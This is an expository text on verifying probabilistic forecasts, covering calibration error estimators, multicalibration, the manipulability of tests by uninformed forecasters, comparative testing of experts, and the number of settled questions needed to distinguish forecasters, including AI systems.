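The ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate would have, but it discriminated better than two of the forecasts that outscored it. Its problem was mostly poor calibration. Zhu and Ebert explain on a forecast verification website that statistical correction can always restore calibration but cannot create discrimination. In Niamey, the correction removed most of the ensemble's calibration error, but its discrimination also fell. The record covers only 86 days, so part of each difference could be due to chance.

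AI forecasts can be well calibrated but contain little information about individual questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave language models only the wording of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions and no way to look anything up. On about 1,500 recent questions, almost all settled after its training data ended, Anthropic's Opus had a calibration error of 0.012 and discrimination of 0.034. With base-rate uncertainty at 0.215, its Brier score was 0.193. Perfect calibration would have lowered that only to about 0.181, so the model mainly lacked information about individual questions. On older questions, whose answers it might have seen in training, both calibration error (0.023) and discrimination (0.048) were higher. Someone who looked only at calibration would have concluded that the model forecast new events better than old ones.

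The base rate is also easy to beat when events follow a trend. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score suited to temperatures. The forecasts' discrimination was 0.079 degrees when measured against the average of all years, but 0.043 degrees against a simple forecast based on the previous summer. A forecaster could therefore have gained almost half of the apparent skill by using the previous summer's temperature.

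### How far chance moves a dot

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% on 100 unrelated questions, the share of the events that happen has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. Results between 61% and 79% are therefore ordinary. With 20 questions the standard error is about 10 points, and anything from 50% to 90% is ordinary. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,100 forecasts of 70%.

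Confident forecasts have smaller standard errors, but their calibration is no easier to check. A calibrated forecaster who says 95% on 20 independent questions has a 36% chance of seeing all 20 events happen, and would then look too cautious.

A chart with more dots is also more likely to have at least one that strays by chance. If each of ten dots has a 5% chance of falling outside its usual range, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* recommends shading the region around the diagonal where a calibrated forecaster's results would usually fall. To find that region, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes as if every forecast were right, redraws the chart each time, and marks the band that contains, say, 90% of the results at each probability. The band is too narrow if the questions are related.

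### Why binned calibration error is unreliable

Researchers often reduce a calibration chart to one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average vertical gap between the dots and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. In small samples this number is too high for a well-calibrated forecaster. Chance moves some dots above the diagonal and others below it, but the measure counts every gap as positive, so the gaps don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 200 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins will have an expected calibration error of about 7 percentage points on average, and one with 2,000 forecasts will still have about 2.

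In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins in each run. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes sense because when a real gap is large, chance shrinks it about as often as it widens it. One consequence is that tests based on the plain binned measure reject well-calibrated models too often, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns.

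Binning can hide errors. If events given 71% happen 79% of the time, and an equal number given 79% happen 71% of the time, a bin that holds both has an average forecast of 75% and a frequency of 75%. Narrower bins would expose the mistake, but each would hold fewer forecasts and so be noisier. The best number of bins grows with the size of the record. For one of the Niamey forecasts, charts of the same 86 days with nine, ten and eleven bins look drastically different.

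If every forecast is different and has its own bin, every observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. Murphy's formula then gives the forecaster a perfect score for discrimination, even if the forecasts were random numbers. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* points out that a finite record gives too optimistic an estimate of the score a forecaster could reach after correction. This is a milder form of the same effect, because the correction is fitted to the same outcomes used to judge it.

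### Better estimates of calibration error

One correction is to subtract the part of the error that chance alone would produce. For 20 forecasts of 70%, chance adds 0.7 × 0.3 / 20, or about 0.01, to the expected squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that an estimate corrected this way is much closer to the true error than the uncorrected one when there are many bins or little data. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative, which means that the observed gap was a little smaller than chance alone would produce on average.

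Roelofs and colleagues also advise giving each bin the same number of forecasts rather than the same width. Their method adds bins as long as the frequencies rise from each bin to the next. They tested on ten image-recognition models whether each measure led to the same choice of correction method as a more careful benchmark. The plain binned measure did so for three models and theirs for seven.

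The charts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* use isotonic regression, which determines the bins from the data. The method assumes that events given higher probabilities happen at least as often as events given lower ones. Suppose the forecasts are 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the outcomes are no, yes, no, yes, yes, or 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 as frequencies. The frequency drops from the second forecast to the third, which violates the assumption, so the method merges those two into one bin with a frequency of ½. The frequencies are now 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, which never decrease, so the method stops.

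The method sets the bins from the record itself, so two analysts with the same record get the same chart. If a forecaster has everything backwards, the method merges all the questions into one bin and gives no credit for discrimination. However, the chart cannot show a true reversal, in which events given 80% happen less often than events given 60%.

Smooth calibration error addresses a different defect, which is that tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change the measured error. Suppose someone forecasts 100 events, 50 of which happen, and gives 49.9% to those that happen and 50.1% to those that do not. If the forecasts are grouped by exact value, their calibration error is 50.1 percentage points. But moving each forecast by a tenth of a point, to 50%, would make them perfectly calibrated, so a sensible measure should give a tiny error.

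The smooth version assigns each probability a weight between −1 and 1, multiplies each forecast's miss (outcome minus forecast) by the weight for its probability, and averages the results. The calibration error is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce, provided that the weights of two probabilities never differ by more than the probabilities do. Forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% must then have almost equal weights, so the error in this example is only 0.05 percentage points.

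*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines miscalibration as how far, on average, the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. Nobody can compute that distance exactly from forecasts and outcomes alone, but in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) give a new proof that the smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with the record.

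Forecasts with a small smooth error can still be unsafe to act on. In the example, anyone who acts only when the forecast exceeds 50% would be wrong on all 100 events. Gopalan and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to forecasts before using them limits such losses. The person would then be right about half the time, as expected with forecasts near 50%.

Błasiok and Nakkiran turned a related measure into a chart. Each point on their curve averages outcomes, giving the most weight to questions with nearby forecasts, and a formula sets how close counts as nearby. On one dataset their measure gave 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016, compared with 0.161 from the usual method with 15 bins. They note that researchers still mostly use the binned version, perhaps because its value is easy to read off a familiar chart.

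### Errors that cancel between subjects

All these methods can miss errors that run in opposite directions in different subjects. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 50 political questions, of which 40 happen, and on 50 sports questions, of which 30 happen. Overall, 70 of the 100 events happen, so the chart shows perfect calibration, but the forecasts are ten points too low on politics and ten too high on sports. In Murphy's split, the lost accuracy counts as a lack of discrimination, because the forecaster gave both groups the same probability.

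Pooling forecasts can also hide miscalibration on prediction markets. Le analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened an estimated 88.6% of the time in politics and 69.1% of the time in weather. In a pool of three political contracts for every seven weather contracts, all priced at 75 cents, about 75% would settle yes, and the prices would look well calibrated.

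Calibration can also change as settlement approaches. Weather prices on Kalshi were too extreme in the last two days but too close to 50% earlier. According to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), even a chart restricted to weather can mix opposite errors, because contracts on unlikely and likely temperatures may drift in different directions.

Drawing a separate chart for each subject leaves fewer questions in each chart. Dividing 100 forecasts of 70% equally among five subjects raises the standard error from 4.6 percentage points to about 10. Le's dataset has the same limitation. It contains 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi but only 6,609 political markets, and all trades in a market share one outcome. By a cautious estimate, about half of the raw variation Le found between subjects, horizons and trade sizes was noise. Le found that political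 prices tended to stay too close to 50% on both exchanges, so that pattern is less likely to be an accident. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms, since a calibrated forecaster tested on 20 separate ones, each with a 5% chance of failing by luck, will fail at least one 64% of the time.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is the stronger requirement that forecasts be calibrated within every subgroup on a chosen list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it out of concern for fairness. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Those forecasts would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would turn away members who were well able to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if the list includes a subgroup that separates those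 members from the rest. Subgroups may overlap, and the list can be very long.

Requiring calibration within subgroups also exposes the forecaster who always says 50%. If political events happen 40% of the time and sports events 60%, that forecaster is miscalibrated on both. To be calibrated within more and more subgroups, a forecaster has to distinguish between questions. Gopalan and Hu report that multicalibration over a rich enough list of subgroups guarantees forecasts that serve many kinds of decisions well, which plain calibration does not.

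The list cannot include every possible subgroup, because one subgroup consists of exactly the events that happened, and only a forecast of 100% is calibrated there. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and 20% in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A might protest that the forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain on A's sunny days and only 20% on B's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The researchers therefore require calibration only on subgroups that a reasonably simple calculation could identify from information available beforehand.

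Their algorithm achieves it by searching the list for a subgroup where forecasts and outcomes disagree by more than a set tolerance, shifting the forecasts there, and repeating until no such subgroup remains. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the length of the list, but quickly as the subgroups or the tolerance get smaller. Under their simplest bound, halving the tolerance multiplies the required sample by 64, although a refined analysis shows that a smaller sample is enough.

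*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that a guarantee of calibration within subgroups covers only the subgroups that someone listed in advance or that a search flagged. The number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes that define them. Ten yes-or-no facts about a question, such as whether it concerns an election or settles within a month, make 1,024 combinations, so a record of 1,000 settled questions averages fewer than one question per combination.

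## Passing a forecasting test without knowledge

Forecasters who know the true probabilities and state them will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid proved this in 1982 for sequences of events, such as rain on successive days, even when each day's weather depends on all the days before. A day's miss is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the true probability. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected miss is zero. The misses on days with a 70% forecast therefore tend to cancel, and the share of those days with rain approaches 70%.

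Calibration is not a good test of knowledge, because forecasters without knowledge can pass it too. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, but chooses forecasts at random in a suitable way, will be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that many journal editors rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after its first version.

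A strategic forecaster is one who picks forecasts to pass the test, whether or not they reflect knowledge.

### A weak test and a fixed rule that beats it

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate the idea with a test that only compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. A strategic forecaster can pass it without randomizing. They forecast 50% on the first day. After that, they forecast 100% if their past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days so far, and 0% if they add up to more.

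Suppose the forecaster says 50% for the first day and it rains. The forecasts add up to 0.5 against one rainy day, so the forecaster says 100% for the second. If it rains again, the gap between the forecast total and the number of rainy days stays at 0.5. If it doesn't, the forecasts add up to 1.5 against one rainy day, and the forecaster switches to 0%. The gap is never more than 0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain.

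This rule amounts to predicting with certainty that each day will repeat the day before. If wet and dry days alternate, the forecaster is wrong every day from the second onward but still passes the test.

### Why calibration requires randomness

A calibration test is harder to beat because it checks the days with each stated probability separately. Every fixed rule fails it for some sequence of weather. An adversary who controls the weather and knows the rule can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Each stated probability is then at least 50 points away from the observed frequency of rain. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use a similar construction to prove that any fixed rule is calibrated only on a small set of sequences, in a technical sense of "small" explained below.

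Nobody thinks the weather is malicious. The adversary is a way of asking whether a guarantee holds in every case, including the worst one.

Randomness protects the forecaster because the adversary has to choose the weather before the forecaster randomly picks that day's forecast. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 45% and 55%. The adversary may know about the coin but cannot arrange for rain to fall only on the 45% days. If half the days are wet, about half the days in each group will be wet, and each forecast will be about five percentage points off.

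The forecaster needs randomness only because an ordinary calibration test treats even 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022) note in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can guarantee a weaker property, continuous calibration, without randomness. This property implies the smooth calibration described in the previous section, which gives nearly equal forecasts nearly equal weights.

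### The minimax proof

Hart found a short proof of Foster and Vohra's theorem in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker who remembers all past forecasts and weather and decides each day, possibly at random, whether it rains. The forecaster tries to minimize the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

In an easier game, the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, and so knows the chance of rain each day. The forecaster announces that chance rounded to the nearest ten points, so the forecast is 70% on days when the chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the frequency of rain will be within about five points of the average chance, and therefore between 60% and 80%. The error is at most ten points, and the same holds for every other forecast. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy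 the rainmaker could use.

If the number of days is fixed in advance, and there are two kinds of weather and a limited list of forecasts, each player has a finite number of possible plans and may choose among them at random. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for finite games of this kind in 1928. By this theorem, if one player can secure a certain result against each random strategy of the other, then that player has a single random strategy that secures the same result against all of them.

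This step is surprising because the same reasoning usually fails. For example, the fact that every lock has a key does not mean that one key opens every lock. The theorem holds because players can randomize. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match. If the first player knows how often the second shows heads, they can choose a side that wins at least half the time. Without knowing this, they can still win half the time against any opponent by tossing the coin, whereas always showing heads would lose to an opponent who always shows tails.

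By the theorem, the forecaster has a single randomized strategy that keeps the expected calibration error to at most ten points against every rainmaker, and therefore for every possible sequence of weather.

Hart also shows that with N evenly spaced forecasts, N³ days are enough for an expected error of at most 1/N. For example, 1,000 days are enough to bring the error down to ten points for a forecaster who uses the ten values 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Rounding accounts for up to five of those points, and chance accounts for the rest, since each forecast is used on about 100 days on average, which gives a standard error of up to five points. For an error of one point, the formula gives a million days, or about 2,700 years. The proof gives the same bound for a forecaster who knows the rainmaker's strategy and rounds, so even a longer record may not show which forecaster has that knowledge.

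The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists without identifying one, but researchers have since found explicit strategies, some of them very simple. All of them adjust later forecasts to earlier weather, so they require outcomes along the way. They don't help someone who has to answer a hundred unrelated questions before any is resolved.

### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

A tester might respond by looking for something better than calibration. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem is much more general, and Olszewski and Sandroni and then Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended the result. Leaving aside technical conditions, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test with these two properties:

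- It accepts true forecasters. Whatever process produces the outcomes, someone who states its true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%.
- It uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the realized path, meaning the probabilities the forecaster stated as events unfolded. It ignores what the forecaster would have said on Wednesday if Tuesday had been dry.

For any such test, a forecaster can randomize their forecasts in a way that passes with a probability as close to 95% as they like, for every possible sequence of outcomes. Dawid recommended the second property as a rule for testing forecasters whose reasoning nobody can inspect, so the theorem applies to the tests that seem most suitable for them.

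The proof is similar to Hart's. A forecaster who knew the process could pass 95% of the time by stating its true probabilities, because the test accepts true forecasters. Since the forecaster has a good reply to each process, the minimax theorem gives one strategy that works against all of them. Most of the difficulty is in extending the theorem to games without a final day.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) assume that the tester rejects a forecaster at some definite date or not at all, and they let the tester also use hypothetical forecasts for days up to that date. Shmaya (2008) drops the definite date, so the verdict may depend on an infinite record. Forecasts for a week or a year ahead do not help the tester either. Shmaya found a test that can catch an ignorant forecaster, but it requires forecasts of events that no finite record can settle, such as whether there will be infinitely many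 rainy days.

Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster can also pass more demanding tests of the same type, such as one that requires calibration on even-numbered days, on days that follow rain, and on every other set in a long list, much as multicalibration does. They show the same for a test that compares the forecaster's probabilities with a version shifted by a fixed amount, and rejects the forecaster unless the outcomes make the shifted version look far less likely.

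Fines do not deter ignorant forecasters. Suppose a tester pays for forecasts and charges $2,000 if the test later rejects them. A true forecaster who fails 5% of the time expects to pay $100 in fines, so the tester must pay at least $100 to get every true forecaster to accept. Any payment above $100 also attracts an ignorant forecaster, even one who judges the offer by its worst case, because the random strategy can keep the chance of rejection as close to 5% as necessary.

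### Ways around the theorem

The forecaster has to know the test, or at least the probability that the tester will choose each of several tests. An AI system trained on a known calibration score would meet this condition. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no strategy can pass every test of this type at once, so keeping the choice of test secret helps the tester.

The theorem also assumes that any process might be producing the outcomes. Suppose everyone knows that the daily chance of rain is never between 40% and 60%. A forecaster who can't tell whether the chance is 30% or 70% would average them to 50%, which the tester can reject outright. The minimax argument then fails, because a mixture of allowed processes may not be allowed. Knowing instead that the chance is always between 40% and 60% does not help the tester, since any average of chances in that range is also in it.

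Limits on computing power can also keep an uninformed forecaster from passing. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a test that uses only the forecasts along the realized path, but cheating on it requires a great deal of computation.

### The global category test

Some tests accept true forecasters without letting ignorant ones be sure of passing, but they require much more from the forecaster. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proved in 2006 that such a test exists, using an additional assumption about infinite sets. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) removed that assumption and explicitly constructed such a test, called the global category test.

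The forecaster must state a complete theory before the first outcome. The theory gives the chance of rain on each day after every possible sequence of earlier rainy and dry days, which takes 1,023 probabilities for ten days and more than a billion for thirty. Someone forecasting one day at a time would state only ten or thirty probabilities.

The tester starts with a list of weather sequences in which every possible beginning, such as wet, dry, dry, has at least one continuation. One such list contains all the sequences that eventually stay dry forever. For each listed sequence, the tester finds a day late enough that, according to the theory, the weather is very unlikely to match the sequence up to that day and depart from it later. The tester chooses these days so that the probabilities of all the unlikely cases add up to at most a half, and repeats the procedure with limits of a quarter,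 an eighth and so on. The theory fails if the actual weather is among the unlikely cases every time, which has probability zero if the theory is true.

To find those days, the tester needs the theory's probabilities for weather that has not happened and mostly never will, so daily forecasts are not enough.

An ignorant forecaster could still draw a theory at random from some collection. The day the tester chooses for a listed sequence depends on the theory, but some day is late enough for almost all of them. If the weather follows the listed sequence until that day, it falls among the unlikely cases of almost every theory the forecaster might have drawn. Olszewski and Sandroni build on this to prove that, however the forecaster randomizes among theories, there are sequences of weather on which the forecaster is certain to fail.

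Such sequences form a set that is large in a topological sense, meaning roughly that its complement is a countable union of sets full of gaps. But a set that is large in this sense can have probability zero. Even the correct theory of a fair coin fails on a topologically large set of sequences, though the coin has zero probability of producing a sequence in that set.

Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge this limit. They do not claim that an uninformed expert is likely to fail or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth, and they do not recommend the test. For any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can choose theories at random in a way that makes passing nearly certain, whichever process on the list is the real one. A deadline removes the remaining protection. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that if the forecaster may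 announce any theory, no test that accepts true forecasters can discredit strategic ones within a number of periods fixed in advance.

### Testing forecasters against each other

Comparing two forecasters is more promising, because their disagreements give the tester something to check. Feinberg and Stewart propose a cross-calibration test, which groups periods by the pair of forecasts the two experts gave. For example, one group might contain all the months in which one expert gave a 40% chance that unemployment would rise and the other gave 30%. The share of those months in which unemployment rose cannot match both forecasts, so if the experts keep disagreeing in this way, at least one of them must fail.

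An informed expert passes this test with probability one, whatever the other experts do. To pass alongside an informed expert, an ignorant one must stay close to the true probabilities in all but a finite number of periods. Feinberg and Stewart prove that any strategy manages this only for a topologically small set of processes. This guarantee has the same weakness as the global category test's, because a topologically small set need not be unlikely. The test also requires a lot of data. If two experts each use ten different probabilities, there are 100 pairs, and the tester needs enough periods with the same pair to estimate a frequency.

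The test is less reliable if every expert might be ignorant. In a stricter version, two ignorant experts can both pass only on a topologically small set of sequences, but this version also rejects some informed experts. For example, if the true chance keeps rising toward 20% without reaching it, an informed expert correctly places it in the bin from 10% up to but not including 20%. The observed frequency approaches 20%, which belongs to the next bin, so the expert fails.

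Feinberg and Stewart also assume that experts can't coordinate their random choices. Ignorant experts who coordinate can act as a single forecaster and pass together. Even without coordination, an ignorant expert who knows the strategies of all the others can pass the ordinary version, because those strategies turn the test into a test of one forecaster.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts* (2008) proposes a simpler method. For each expert, the tester multiplies together the probabilities the expert gave to what actually happened, and prefers the expert with the larger product. The logarithm of each product is that expert's total log score, so the method compares the experts by a proper scoring rule. If one expert is informed, then with high probability either the test picks that expert or the uninformed expert's forecasts were close to the informed expert's in all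 but a fixed number of periods. That number does not depend on the process or on the uninformed expert's strategy.

This test only compares two forecasters, so one will usually come out ahead even if neither knows anything. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. If it rains on five of the first ten days, the product of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes is about 135 times larger for the first forecaster, though the true chance of rain was 50% each day and both were wrong.

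Kavaler and Smorodinsky also prove that no test can always rank a correct forecaster above an incorrect one. If two forecasters disagree only on the first day, when one says 50% and the other 60%, only that day's outcome can help tell them apart.

### Calibration without accuracy

The theorems show that an uninformed forecaster can pass a test, but not that such a forecaster can match an informed rival's score. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that strategic forecasts may pass while staying far from the true probabilities. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who has noticed the pattern scores 0. Foster and Hart conclude from this example that testers should judge experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

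The theorems do not apply to a fixed pass mark on the Brier score, because such a mark rejects some true forecasters. If the mark is 0.20, someone who correctly gives a 50% chance to every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25 and fails. A score of 0.25 alone could reflect either the forecaster's ignorance or unpredictable events. A rival's score on the same questions can reduce this doubt, because a score of 0.10 would show that a much better result was possible.

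Foster and Hart also show that someone with no knowledge of the weather can correct another person's calibration. When the forecaster says 70%, for example, the corrector instead states how often it rained on earlier days with that forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, forecasting 40% would have lowered the average Brier penalty on those days from 0.33 to 0.24. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this procedure, which they call "calibeating", improves the Brier score by at least the calibration error in Murphy's split, whatever the weather and the original forecasts. A randomized version is itself calibrated, and another version can improve on several forecasters at once.

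Like other corrections of this kind, calibeating cannot add discrimination that the original forecasts lack. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days, so that the chance of rain is 90% after a first wet day and 10% after a second. A forecaster who has noticed this can give those probabilities, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.09 on those days. A forecaster who says 50% on all of them has an expected penalty of 0.25, and correcting that single number cannot separate the two kinds of day.

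Calibeating also shows why the order of forecasts matters. Someone who sees a miscalibrated expert's forecast before stating their own can get a better Brier score than the expert without knowing anything about the weather. A better score is therefore evidence of independent knowledge only if the winner could not see the other forecasts first.

### Contracts that screen out charlatans

Most of these theorems treat expertise as already knowing the true probabilities. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) treats it as the ability to learn them. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite research on geopolitical forecasting tournaments in which people who revised their forecasts more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time. If learning is impossible, any contract that every expert would accept is one that every charlatan would accept too, which agrees with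 the earlier results. If experts can learn, a simple contract can distinguish some of them from charlatans.

Under this contract the tester pays the forecaster a fixed sum. The forecaster names the outcome they consider least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. Whitmeyer and Zhang give an example with two models of the world, which assign a 75% chance to opposite outcomes. For a drug trial, for instance, the "good drug" model would give a 75% chance of success and the "bad drug" model a 75% chance of failure.

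A charlatan who considers the two models equally likely gives success a ½ chance, and so has a ½ chance of incurring the penalty whichever outcome they name. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct model ¾ of the time, then name the outcome that the study makes less likely. That outcome has a ¼ chance of happening if the study is right and a ¾ chance if it is wrong, so the expert's chance of incurring the penalty is ¾ × ¼ + ¼ × ¾, or ⅜.

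To see how the contract separates them, suppose the payment is $7,500, the penalty is $16,000 and the pilot study costs $1,000. The table shows what each person expects to gain by accepting, if the expert runs the study only when it is worthwhile.

| Belief in the "good drug" model | Charlatan's expected gain | Expert's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$500 | $500 |
| 55% | −$100 | $500 |
| 60% | $300 | $500 |
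| 75% | $1,500 | $1,500 |

An expert and a charlatan with the same belief can make different choices, because only the expert can reduce the risk of the penalty. The contract separates them before the outcome is known, because the charlatan declines it at the start.

The contract deters only charlatans who are nearly undecided, here those who give the "good drug" model a probability between about 44% and 56%. A charlatan with a firmer opinion accepts, even if that opinion is wrong. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans of every belief. The method may still work if charlatans can learn a little, as long as experts can reduce their risk by sufficiently more than charlatans can.

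The tester also has to know in advance roughly how much experts can learn and what it costs them. If the pilot study cost $3,000, experts would not run it under this contract, because it saves them at most $2,000 in expected penalties. The tester could raise both the payment and the penalty, but if there is no known limit on what the study might cost, no single contract is sure to work. When learning costs experts more than they can gain from it, they stop doing it, and every charlatan will again accept any contract that all experts would accept.

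## How many settled questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

An ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test but will rarely match an informed rival's score on the same questions. A better score can still come from luck, and ruling that out often takes hundreds or thousands of settled questions.

### The score difference

Suppose an event has probability q. An accurate forecaster says q, and a biased forecaster says q + d. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score difference is the biased forecaster's Brier penalty minus the accurate forecaster's:

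(q + d − X)² − (q − X)² = d² + 2d(q − X).

Suppose an event has probability q, and an accurate forecaster says q while a biased one says q + d. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast, so the biased forecaster's score minus the accurate one's is d² + 2d(q − X). X equals q on average, so the average difference is d². The variance of X is q(1 − q), so the variance of the difference is 4d²q(1 − q). If the biased forecaster says 60% on an even-odds question, the difference is 0.11 when the event doesn't happen and −0.09 when it does. The accurate forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01, a tenth of the standard deviation.

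Over n unrelated questions, the average difference has a standard error of 2d√(q(1 − q)/n). The usual test declares one forecaster better if the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives two equally good forecasters a 5% chance of a false verdict. Statistical power is the chance that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting d² equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

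n = 7.84 × 4q(1 − q)/d².

| Biased forecaster's error | Questions needed if the true chance is 50% | If it is 80% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 196 | 125 | 71 |
| 10 points | 784 | 502 | 282 |
| 5 points | 3,136 | 2,007 | 1,129 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 12,544 | 7,056 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Switching to the log score only reduces the number needed for a ten-point error on even-odds questions from 784 to 774.

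A short record can favor the more accurate forecaster by too little to prove much. If one forecaster correctly gives every event a 50% chance and another gives 60%, the second scores better whenever more than 55% of the events happen. Over 100 questions this occurs 14% of the time, and the two tie 5% of the time. The accurate forecaster leads in the other 82% of records, but the lead is large enough for the test to detect in only 18% of all records.

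Serafini and colleagues therefore recommend calculating a range for the expected score difference and choosing neither forecaster if the range includes zero. With 100 questions and an observed difference of 0.01, the range in this example runs from about −0.01 to 0.03. A range that includes zero can mean that the forecasters are about equally good or that the record is too short.

Usually neither forecaster is exactly right. If q is the true probability and m is the midpoint between the two forecasts, the same calculation gives n = 7.84 × q(1 − q)/(m − q)². When q is 50%, forecasts of 60% and 65% have a midpoint 12.5 points from q, so 125 questions are enough to show that 60% is better. Forecasts of 40% and 60% are equally wrong, so no number of questions will show that one is better.

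All these numbers assume that the forecasters differ in the same way on every question. If the biased forecaster gives the correct probability on nine questions out of ten and is ten points off on the tenth, a comparison on even-odds questions takes about 7,900 questions instead of 784. Only the questions on which the forecasts differ help to tell them apart.

### An edge over the market price

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made a similar calculation for their benchmark, which measures an AI system's edge as the market price's Brier penalty minus the system's. They assumed even odds, a 15-point gap between the system's forecast and the market price, and a one-sided test, which checks only whether the system is better.

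| True edge over the market | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Detecting an edge of 0.008 takes 2,200 questions, and detecting an edge of 0.003 takes 15,500. An edge of 0.02 would take 441 questions to detect with a two-sided test, like the one used for the earlier table, instead of 348 with a one-sided test.

An edge of 0.02 is large. If the system's and the market's forecasts always differ by 15 points, an edge of that size means the system is within one point of the true probability while the market is 14 points off.

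Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated the paper's results for individual agents. They named the agents after real AI models, but the scores are not evidence about those models. They designed three of the agents to know more than the market, yet after about 350 questions the test could not distinguish any of the three from the market. The best of them had an edge of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036.

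The simulated agents stayed closer to the market price than the power analysis assumed, so their standard error was less than half the 0.0080 that the formula predicts. At that noise level, detecting an edge of 0.0049 would take about 1,200 questions, not the 5,800 the formula gives. Planning such a test therefore requires estimating both the edge and the typical gap between the forecasts.

By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, doubling the gap between a system's forecasts and the market's doubles the standard error, so bolder forecasts help only if the system's edge grows faster than the gap. The two authors nevertheless suggest that bolder forecasts shrink the standard error, and that scoring only the questions on which the system clearly disagrees with the market could therefore speed up the comparison. Dropping the questions on which the system and the market nearly agree changes little,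 because those questions add almost nothing to the total difference or its noise.

### Questions that depend on each other

Generating questions automatically makes long records easier to get. The roughly 1,500 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated would be enough to detect a seven-point error on even-odds questions if they were unrelated. But they all covered the same three months, and a single event, such as a government shutdown, can affect many of them.

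Related questions reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision. If the questions come in groups of k, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose 780 questions come in groups of ten, each group about one election, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The record then gives about as much information as 210 unrelated questions, or only 78 if the correlation is 1. A tester who ignored the correlation of 0.3 would underestimate the standard error by nearly half and declare a difference between two equally good forecasters 31% of the time, instead of 5%.

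The usual remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which treat each group's total score difference as a single observation. Another is the block bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random, with repetition, until there are as many as in the original record, then recalculates the average difference. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend either method for rounds with several questions on one theme. Both give a more accurate margin of error, but neither can recover the lost precision, and both are unreliable when there are only a few groups.

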